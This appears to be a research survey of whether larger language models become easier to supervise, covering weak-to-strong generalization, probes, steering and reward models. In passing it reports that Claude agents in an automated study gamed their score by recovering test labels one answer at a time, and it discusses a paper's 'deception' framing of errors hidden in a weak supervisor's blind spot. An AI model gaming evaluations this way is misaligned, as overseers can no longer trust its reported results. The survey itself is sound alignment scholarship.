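# Where Larger Language Models Do Not Become Easier to Steer or Supervise

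## What pointing at a concept means, and why it was expected to get easier with scale

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, using human judgments about which outputs are good. A long-standing problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is that people can only judge what they can check, and a capable model can produce code or arguments that nobody can check in full.

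A hopeful answer is that the judgments need not teach the model much, because a network that predicts text about honesty, cruelty or arithmetic well has probably formed internal representations of those things. A *concept* here is a property of inputs or outputs, such as "this answer is true". *Pointing* at a concept means using a prompt or a handful of labels to select one the model already has, instead of teaching it a new one. People commonly expect pointing to get easier with scale, meaning model size or training compute, because larger models should represent more concepts, and represent them more cleanly. Pointing did get easier with scale on many language tasks, but on others the trend was flat or weak, and in some cases pointing got harder.

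### Where the expectation comes from

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) set out an early version of the argument. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but it would not mark which molecules make up a tree. Counting trees with it would also require an "embedding", which locates the concept inside the model. A molecule-level simulation of people would likewise contain human values without marking where they are. On this view, the hard part is finding the concept in the model, and learning a model that contains it is comparatively easy.

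Neural networks look more promising than molecular simulations because in some of them "tree" corresponds to a single neuron or a single direction in the network's activity. The essay explains this by natural abstraction, the idea that some concepts summarize the information about an object that matters at a distance, and that a network that cannot track every detail benefits from using such summaries. It gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems end up with a simple embedding of human values.

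That argument does not imply steady improvement with size, because limited capacity pushes a network towards summaries. The molecular simulation, the best predictor of all, has no simple embedding for trees. The labels must also be good enough to indicate the intended concept, yet too poor for the learner to model how the labelers produced them, since modeling the labelers can fit the labels better than using the concept. The essay concedes that no such middle range may exist, and gives the whole route to alignment about a 10% chance of working. A more capable learner would presumably narrow the range. A participant in the forum discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* similarly suggested that larger models might form a crisper concept of "cheese" across languages, but at some point become so powerful that the concept is hard to extract again.

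### Holding a concept without using it

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A model represents a concept linearly if some direction in the space of those numbers separates inputs that fit the concept from inputs that don't. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presented evidence that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements this way.

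Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how next-word prediction can produce such a direction. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Over a longer stretch of training, it learned to separate true statements from false ones, because doing so improves its predictions. This mechanism doesn't make the output true, since after a run of false statements the same direction should help the model predict another false one.

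A model can also encode an answer that it almost never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, using either scores from the model's output probabilities or a simple classifier that reads its activations. The classifier ranked answers better, by a relative average of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The gap between the two methods varied widely, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, and three models of similar size cannot show how it changes with scale.

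### Four ways to point

The most familiar way to point a model at a concept is with a prompt, where a user describes the task or gives a few solved examples before the question, without changing the model's weights. Another way is to finetune the model on labels, which does change the weights. There may be only a few labels, or they may come from someone who makes mistakes, and researchers call labels of the second kind weak labels.

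The other two ways work on the activations directly. To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labeled examples through the model, records the activations and fits a simple classifier to detect the concept from them, without changing the model. A steering vector is meant to push the model towards a concept. The researcher takes a direction **v**, often the average difference between activations on examples with and without the concept, and adds α**v** to the activations while the model runs, where α sets the strength of the push.

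### Three questions that come apart

Success with one of these methods is limited evidence that the others will work, because they test different things: whether the model represents the concept at all, whether limited labels or a prompt select it from everything else the model represents, and whether acting on the representation changes what the model does.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) separates the first two with a deliberately unfair test. The experimenters imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, then built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and applied a method that elicits labels from a model without using any external labels. The method did no better than chance. A model of that size can surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated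 that this was the property to judge by. Even an explicit request may not be enough. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), most of the methods labeled examples by the more salient of two features, regardless of which one the prompt asked for.

A concept can also be readable from a model's activations but not usable for controlling behavior, because the readable direction may have no causal connection to the output (*Representation Without Control*, 2026). In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes could read a model's estimate of its audience's expertise, but pushing along that direction did not steer the output. Directions for other internal states did shift behavior as predicted.

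A failure of this kind may only mean that the experimenter chose a poor direction or pushed too gently. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tried to rule out both explanations for empathy by using a direction taken from the model's own text generation and intervening at every layer. Automated empathy scores still moved at most partway, although a sentiment direction does control output under the same kind of intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for truthful and deceptive answers by breaking the activations into smaller features and altering them in groups. Altering features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's verdict but not the model's true-or-false answers, while altering a smaller set that the probe and the model shared changed both.

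The reverse inference, from successful steering to how the model works internally, also fails. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a vector which reliably makes a model more polite can be used to control politeness, but doesn't by itself show that the model computes with a politeness variable. If probe accuracy rises with model size, that is therefore evidence about representation, and whether larger models are easier to supervise or steer has to be tested separately.

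### The weak-to-strong experiment

The best-known test of the second question is Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available, so they let a small model stand in for the human. For each task they did the following:

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, using half of the training data. This is the weak supervisor.
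2. They ran the supervisor on the other half and kept its predictions, mistakes included, as weak labels.
3. They finetuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. They finetuned the same large model on correct labels instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

A test set with correct labels then gives three accuracies, which combine into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

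PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 60.7%, and a student trained on correct labels 63.7%. The supervisor's student therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 0.58.

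It is not obvious that PGR should ever be positive, because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor, including its errors. With unlimited data, the student would presumably become a perfect copy. The hope for a positive PGR depends on the large model already representing the task, so that the labels only need to identify it.

### What happened on language tasks

The language experiments used 22 standard classification datasets, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, recast as yes-or-no questions. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, which is what scale means here. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. PGR stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors, rose with both supervisor and student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with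 student size is the main evidence for the hope that pointing at a concept gets easier with scale.

The widest gap, between the smallest supervisor and the largest student, was harder: the median PGR there was about 25%. An extra term in the training objective, the confidence loss, raised it to nearly 80%. In effect the student no longer trains on the weak label alone. Its target becomes

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no

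so that a student which confidently disagrees with its supervisor gets some reinforcement for doing so. The method did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students. Burns and colleagues also set the maximum α at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the trend with size under this loss does not compare quite like with like.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment in 2024 with open models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, which is weak evidence that it helps in general (p = 0.135), though the original results also show little effect at about these model sizes.

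The prompting results were a second sign that pointing gets easier with scale. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared finetuning with a prompt containing five correctly labeled examples. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes, then improved sharply and became competitive with finetuning on many tasks in the largest models. Accuracy dropped when the weak supervisor labeled the five examples. For the largest students, prompting still matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better.

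These results date from 2023, but the experimental design is still in use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the same steps and the same PGR as the usual setup. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for better training methods on a chat-preference task, with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Earlier methods, tuned by hand, reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, so they were partly tuning on the test set. One of their better methods gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, because the base model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects that its way of eliciting those preferences was too crude. The 0.97 also comes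 from a single pair of small models, so it does not show how PGR changes with model size.

Growing the student while keeping the supervisor fixed makes the student more capable but also widens the gap between the two models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two were close in size. A 7-billion-parameter supervisor helped a 7-billion student more than a 1.5-billion supervisor did. The paper also reports that larger students gain more, but in its example the supervisor grew too, from 1.5 billion parameters with a 3-billion student to 3 billion with a 7-billion student.

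### Salience

Burns and colleagues attribute their successes to salience, suggesting that weak supervision should work when the wanted concept already stands out inside the strong model. EleutherAI usefully restates this in terms of prior probability. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth much more strongly, and limited training does not overcome that prior.

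On this reading, the outcome depends on how salient the right answer is compared with the supervisor's mistakes, and one of the 2023 experiments supports this. The team added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In the ordinary setup, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, which favors the hope that supervision gets easier with scale. But the students had no special training in imitating small models, whereas future models will have read a great deal of human writing, and the paper warns that they may easily reproduce human errors.

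Salience has no agreed measure. Burns and colleagues tried measuring it with linear probes. A probe trained with correct labels on the large model's final activations reached 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for full finetuning. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels, a new probe trained with correct labels reached 78%. The weak labels had made the true concept easier to read despite their errors, so salience depends at least partly on training. The paper lists "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among its open questions.

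Later work has approached the gap in several ways. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, treat the problem as transferring a latent concept and prove that weak supervision can succeed by eliciting knowledge the strong model already has. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the internal representations of both models to derive a measure that predicts trends in student performance without labels. For facts, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) lets the model write freely about a subject, 90 tokens from each of two neutral openings, and records whether the fact appears. How often a fact appears predicts whether a separate readout of the model's internals will surface it. This measure is workable for someone's nationality or profession, but it is less clear what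 the equivalent would be for honesty.

Salience may increase with pretraining frequency, which is how often something occurs in the training text. If so, the 22 language tasks were a favorable test. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks had probably appeared in pretraining in some form, and that this could make their results too optimistic. Their image experiment partly addresses this concern, since its student models had never seen a classification label in pretraining and still beat their supervisor.

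### Three ways the trend can fail

"Larger models are not easier to supervise" can describe quite different results. In the mildest case, the score stays flat as the student grows. PGR stayed roughly flat, at around 10%, when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer.

A second possibility is that the student keeps improving but recovers a falling share of a growing gap. In the image experiment, using a larger student with the same supervisor raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, while the ceiling rose from 63.7% to 74.9%. The student's lead over its supervisor grew by 85%, but the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling grew by 158%, so PGR fell from 57.8% to 41.5%. The larger student is still the better choice, although the supervision leaves more of its ability unrecovered.

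The third is a fall in absolute performance, where the larger student is less accurate than the smaller one. In chess, PGR fell as students grew, and the accuracy curves bent in a way that may indicate such a fall. A student can even do worse than its weaker supervisor, which makes PGR negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found this for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption when the supervisor had learned from different data than it was labeling, though that experiment concerns mismatched data rather than model size.

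## Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

The flat result on chatbot preferences matters because developers use reward models to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When people can't judge the answers well, the quality of the chatbot's training depends heavily on whether the reward model learns what they were trying to judge or just copies their judgments, mistakes included.

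### The ChatGPT preference task

Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own comparison data, a mixture of several datasets behind ChatGPT's reward models. Each example consists of a conversation *d* that ends with a user's message, and two candidate replies, c₁ and c₂. The team replaced the language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward r(d, c), and turned the difference between two rewards into a probability:

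P(c₂ preferred) = σ(r(d, c₂) − r(d, c₁))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 50%. The supervisor learned from human choices on half of the comparisons and labeled the other half with its own probabilities. The student then trained on those labels for one pass.

Students usually recovered about 10% of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling. This share, called performance gap recovered (PGR), almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student had only a little more compute than the supervisor, and it did not improve with student size. Accuracies ranged only from about 60% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%, so a PGR of 10% amounts to roughly one percentage point at most. The gap is wider for larger students, so the same PGR should make them slightly more accurate, but most of their additional ability stays unused.

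The team also tried bootstrapping, in which the supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on. In preliminary experiments, this did not improve results on preferences. That makes sense if small steps in model size don't recover a larger share of the performance gap than big steps do.

### Overfitting within a single pass

These students could overfit to the supervisor's labels even though they saw each comparison only once. They could get better at predicting those labels, including the mistaken ones, while getting worse at predicting what people prefer. The more usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, tends to take several passes through the data.

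When the gap between the two models was large, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. With small gaps, it typically kept rising throughout. Stopping each run at its most accurate point added about 5 points of PGR, but finding that point requires the true labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger model would not have. EleutherAI raises the same problem for the whole approach, since checking that a student generalized in the desired direction takes a signal more reliable than the weak supervision.

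Overfitting does not explain why the students did worse on preferences than on the language tasks. Even if training on preferences had stopped at the best possible point, most of the gap would have remained unrecovered. Stopping at the best point would have added 15 points on the language tasks, so the students there lost more to overfitting and still ended up with a higher PGR.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did, as on the language tasks, so they were not simply copying more. When there are only two possible answers, each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one. A student that overturns 20 labels in 100, 11 of them wrong, is therefore only two percentage points more accurate than its supervisor. On this task, larger students apparently corrected mistakes only slightly more often than they introduced them.

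### Generative finetuning

If weak labels work by selecting a concept that already stands out in the student model, making that concept stand out more before training on the labels should help. Earlier work had found that finetuning a language model on unlabeled online reviews makes it represent sentiment prominently. Burns and colleagues did the equivalent for preferences. They took the same conversations and replies, removed the information about which reply people had chosen, and trained the student to predict the text word by word, which they call generative finetuning. Tracking whether a reply so far is careful or sloppy presumably helps the model predict the rest, and this is close to what the human raters judged.

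Generative finetuning added about 10 to 20 points of performance gap recovered (PGR). The ceiling model received the same extra training, so the student had no advantage over it from seeing more relevant text. But the supervisor did not receive the training, and that alone can raise PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 62%, the student 63% and the ceiling 72%, for a PGR of 10%. If the extra training lifts the student and ceiling by one point each, PGR rises to 2/11, or 18%, although the student is still 9 points below the ceiling. PGR also improved when the supervisors received generative finetuning, so this effect is not the whole explanation.

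Combining generative finetuning with early stopping on the true labels raised PGR to about 30 to 40%. The paper describes this as competitive with its language and chess results, but it is best read as an estimate of what a very good stopping rule could achieve. The students in the best preference runs were also at about the level of GPT-3.5, whereas the headline language and chess results used GPT-4.

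Burns and colleagues caution that learning to predict the text showed the student what better answers look like, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models. The text did not directly reveal the preference labels, since it also included the replies that people ranked worst. A similar concern is that pretraining had already exposed the models to the language tasks. Nobody could supply a superhuman model with superhuman replies in the same way. The researchers suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but left that experiment for later.

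### What Claude agents found

Wen and colleagues returned to preferences in April 2026 in their automated study, using much smaller models. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base. The team chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial and each training run took less than two hours. The training comparisons came from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined held-out comparisons from those datasets with two reward-model benchmarks not used in training, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

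Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best of these gave the human result of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 raised that to 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, uses information that plain finetuning does not. It treats the supervisor as a noisy channel, meaning a source that sometimes reports the wrong answer, and estimates the error rate for each example.

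1. Before any training, the method asks the strong model which of two answers is better, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the answers. Each time it records a margin, log P(A) − log P(B), where P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to choosing answer A.
2. For every comparison, it notes how confident the supervisor was, the strong model's average margin, how much that margin varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
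3. From these features it estimates how likely the supervisor is to give each label if A is truly better, and if B is. It picks the estimates under which the observed weak labels are most probable, so it needs no true labels.
4. It combines both opinions by Bayes' rule. The probability that A is better is proportional to the strong model's prior belief in A times the probability of the observed weak label if A is better.
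5. It softens the uncertain results, trains the student on them, re-estimates the supervisor's errors using the student's predictions, and repeats the cycle once more.

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and picks B, while the strong model initially gave A an 80% chance. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for B, so A ends up at 63% and the method overturns the label. If the strong model had initially given A only 55%, A would end up at 34% and the weak label would stand. In this simple case, the strong model can correct the supervisor only where it starts out more than 70% sure of a different answer. The method literally applies an idea from EleutherAI's reading of salience, that the student's prior has to outweigh the supervisor's evidence.

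Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. It used the weak labels to decide which end of the direction meant "better", to decide which examples to trust, and to train the student in a first pass. A second stage used no labels and rewarded the student for confident judgments that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. This small model therefore contained a great deal of information about preferences that methods designed to find it could extract.

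The team also tried two methods found on the chat data on other tasks, allowing changes to their settings but not to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on computer code, where it scored about twice the human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the strong model's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

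These transfer results are probably better evidence than the 0.97. Some agents not only chose among methods by their test scores but also recovered individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. A method that still works on a different task is less likely to have succeeded because of such tricks.

### One trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The production test used the noisy-channel method on helpfulness comparisons, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong model. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the research report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The best configuration improved held-out accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

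As the worked example above shows, the base model's weak preferences mattered because the method corrects few labels when margins are small, which makes it close to ordinary training on the supervisor's output. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they elicited those preferences. They had the model choose between A and B with a single token, and had not tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each answer.

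The result is a reason for caution about moving methods between settings, but it provides little evidence about how supervision changes with size. The model family, data and training system all changed along with the scale, and the team tested no sizes in between. They also tried only one method, which agents had developed on a particular pair of small models. The result is reported as a gain in points rather than a PGR, so readers can't tell how much there was to recover. Wen and colleagues expect that methods relying on a model's untrained judgment could work better on large models than on small ones. On a different problem, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents' fixes for behaviors such as deception held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

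### Transfer to other preference datasets

A reward model has to score answers that differ from those it was trained on, and high accuracy on similar comparisons doesn't guarantee accuracy on these. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, using three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student learned from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

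The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Llama models judged correctly when HelpSteer3 was the training dataset. In the last row, the strong model instead learned from correct labels in whichever dataset it was tested on.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, weak HelpSteer3 labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
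| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Strong model, correct labels from the tested dataset | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The student scores higher than its supervisor on every dataset, but on Anthropic Helpful it is barely better than guessing. Weak labels are only part of the reason, because the same model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels still reaches 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, more than 11 points lower than when it is trained on Anthropic Helpful directly.

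Averaged over all transfers, students trained with ordinary weak supervision fell 6.37 points short of a strong model trained on the target dataset. Students trained on correct labels from the original dataset still fell 5.22 points short, so weak supervision added only 1.15. The poor transfer is therefore mostly a general problem with preference data. In one case, the Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, a point below the much smaller supervisor, and better weak-to-strong methods could hardly fix that.

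Le and colleagues reduced the smaller part, the loss due to weak supervision, from 1.15 points to 0.23 with a method called Anchor, but nearly all of the 5.22 points remained. Anchor penalizes the student when its activations move too far from those of the original pretrained model, on the theory that training on one dataset overwrites features that would be useful on others. In a separate check, linear probes trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels predicted preferences better from the anchored model's activations than from the ordinary student's on all three helpfulness datasets.

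The datasets differ in many ways. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings, and those in the other two datasets come from people. The study does not separate the effects of these differences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that a reward model generalizes well when it has learned large differences in reward between better and worse answers and its training comparisons cover the kinds it will face. In the paper's experiments with four preference datasets, coverage helped explain accuracy beyond what the size of the reward differences explained.

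On the datasets they were trained on, Le and colleagues' Llama students did far better than OpenAI's. With ordinary weak supervision, PGR ranged from 32% to 146% across the six datasets. These percentages are unstable because the gaps were only 2 to 5 points. For the Qwen models on Anthropic Helpful, the gap was 0.26 points, so a student that beat its supervisor by 0.45 points had a PGR of 173%. Still, the Llama students beat their supervisors by 1 to 5 points, so preference data doesn't always lead to a PGR as low as 10%. Unlike OpenAI's base models, the Llama models were already instruction-tuned, and each learned from one dataset at a time instead of a mixture. Le and colleagues tested only one size of student per family, so their results can't show a trend with scale.

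### Could noisy human labels explain it?

Burns and colleagues did not determine why results were so much worse for reward models than for the language tasks. The human preference labels are an obvious possible cause, since people disagree about which answer is better and sometimes click the wrong one.

Random errors in the test labels would lower the measured accuracies but leave PGR unchanged. If a fraction *e* of the test labels have flipped at random, then

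measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

and this applies equally to supervisor, student and ceiling. When PGR subtracts and divides them, *e* drops out. Suppose the true accuracies are 70%, 72% and 90%, for a PGR of 10%. If a fifth of the labels flip, the measured values become 62%, 63.2% and 74%, and PGR is still 10%. Random noise could thus explain why the accuracies on OpenAI's task are so low and close together, but not why students recover so little. Noise in the training labels is harder to dismiss, because it might hurt a small supervisor more than a large ceiling model.

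Systematic errors, by contrast, can raise the ceiling. If raters on one project tend to reward a certain tone, a large model trained on their choices can learn to predict that habit and score higher as a result. A student that sees only the supervisor's labels may miss the subtler habits, which lowers its PGR even though it has lost nothing useful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) draws a related distinction between disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, which better procedures can remove, and disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experiences, which is information about the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports substantial gains across benchmarks when ordinary reward models are trained on verified, clearly specified preference data. This is evidence of what a reward model can achieve with good labels, but it doesn't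 show how much of that performance a weak supervisor can recover.

Noise may not be the main cause. In Wen and colleagues' study, most standard methods also reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on mathematics and code, where an answer is either right or wrong. The team had deliberately made those tasks hard, and the models were small, but the result shows that recovery can be low even when labels are not subjective.

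### Several concepts in one target

A rater's judgment that one answer is better may combine several concepts, such as accuracy, tone, completeness and safety, with weights that vary by question and rater. A pretrained model could represent each concept well without representing the particular combination that one company's raters used. The reward model would then have to learn the weights from the labels, and a larger model would have little advantage in predicting them.

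OpenAI's target was a mixture in that it pooled several datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* concludes that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" and questions whether one reward model can capture them all. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It extracted the direction in a reward model's activations that best represents the preferences shared by 941 users. None of 11 nameable concepts came close to capturing these shared preferences. The direction aligned with 7 of the concepts more than a random direction would, but the cosine similarities were only 0.03 to 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. Answer length hardly predicted preferences, and the direction transferred only partly to a second dataset.

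The transfer results also fit this explanation. If each dataset has its own mixture, correct labels from one will be imperfect labels for another, which would produce a loss like the 5.22 points in Le and colleagues' decomposition. Differences in style and length would also produce such a loss, so the transfer results are at best weak evidence for the explanation.

Conflicts between training goals might become harder to supervise as the student grows. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, trained students on a weak model's harmlessness labels, using models from the smallest GPT-2 to the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT. In one version, the student also learned from human-labeled helpfulness comparisons, which partly conflict with harmlessness. With this conflict, the student got some comparisons wrong that it had judged correctly without it. As the gap between the two models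 grew, a larger share of these errors fell in the weak model's blind spot, meaning cases that the strong model could judge confidently when trained on correct labels but the weak one could not.

Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the score measures where errors fall, and it can rise without the student intending to mislead. A more capable student also knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so the blind spot grows and even random errors would fall in it more often. The practical worry remains, because as the gap widens, the supervisor is less able to notice what the student gave up on one goal to satisfy another.

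### Low salience

Burns and colleagues' framework suggests that preferences recover poorly because they aren't salient in a pretrained model. The gain from generative finetuning supports this explanation, since that step supplied no preference labels, and the weak margins of Sonnet 4's base model also fit it. But the gain may have come from leakage, and the margins may reflect a crude question. The explanation also risks being circular, because without an independent measure of salience, "the concept wasn't salient" may mean only that the labels failed to bring it out.

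The agents' methods that used the 4-billion-parameter model's own judgments recovered most of the gap on public preference data, where ordinary finetuning had recovered less than a quarter. The model evidently had the relevant information, but weak labels alone were not enough to pick it out. Low salience in this sense depends on both the concept and the method used to specify it, so a better method can partly make up for it.

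*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, found that a much larger model was only modestly better at judging preferences from a prompt, a smaller gain than expected if preferences simply became more salient with size. A prompted Qwen model with 235 billion parameters chose the preferred answer 69.8% of the time, about 3 points more than a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging. A conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data scored 70.0% and ranked answers far more consistently. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, but it suggests that preference labels supply something that scale alone does not.

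Low salience and a mixed target are hard to tell apart in any of these results, since a combination of qualities peculiar to one group of raters would not stand out. If the mixture is the problem, weak supervision on each quality separately, such as factual accuracy or politeness, should recover much more than weak supervision on the overall verdict, and the results should improve with student size as they did on the language tasks. If, for some other reason, preferences are hard to select, separating the qualities should help much less.

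## Preference models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

OpenAI's student models learned preferences from a smaller model's labels, so their results mix the effect of size with the effect of weak supervision. Training on people's own choices removes the weak supervisor. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models, also called reward models, on 15 million human judgments. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, varied the amount of preference data and the size of the pretrained model, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models became much better at recognizing flawed and incorrect answers, but not clearly better at predicting which of two acceptable answers a person or GPT-4 would prefer.

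### Votes as training labels

The judgments come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. For each question, the team picked two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred.

The researchers chose StackExchange after training 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange model did best on every outside benchmark. It agreed with 62.8% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, while the Quora model agreed with 60.2% and the Reddit model with 55.1%. A model trained only on the mathematics site reached 62.9%, so training probably did not help with general chat by teaching the subjects people chat about. Pairs separated by one or two votes were as useful as pairs separated by eleven or more. Close votes are presumably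 noisier, so noise in the training labels does not seem to have been the main limit.

The models score answers in the same way as OpenAI's reward models, and training minimizes the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(question, preferred answer) − r(question, other answer))

where σ again turns the difference between two scores r into a probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and the loss on a test set can rise even if the model picks the right answer as often as before. Wang and colleagues report most of their trends as test losses.

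### Three patterns

Three of the test sets contain deceptive answers, such as a good answer with a factual error inserted or a fluent one that doesn't address the question. On all three, the loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size.

On six test sets with objectively correct answers, the benefit depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on short Python programs and on following checkable instructions, but its loss rose on harder programming tasks and graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six. Training on the same votes brought out a judgment of correctness in the largest model that it did not bring out in the smaller ones, which fits the hope that larger models are easier to steer. But the largest model also knows more science, so the result does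 not show whether it improved because it was easier to steer or because it had more knowledge to draw on.

For subjective preferences, the team used Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings by trained annotators, and GPT-4's helpfulness labels for the RMB benchmark. More training data stopped helping early on and sometimes raised the loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model differed clearly from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which differed little from each other.

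On RMB's harmlessness test, as training data grew, the loss fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leveled off for the 7-billion model and rose for the 72-billion model. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to growing caution about questions that only sound dangerous, such as one about weapons in a game.

### Length as an early shortcut

The voters usually preferred the longer answer. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out StackExchange pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Always choosing the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model had already learned something else, but it relied heavily on length. With more training, accuracy hardly changed on the pairs where the longer answer had won. On the other pairs it rose slowly, by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled.

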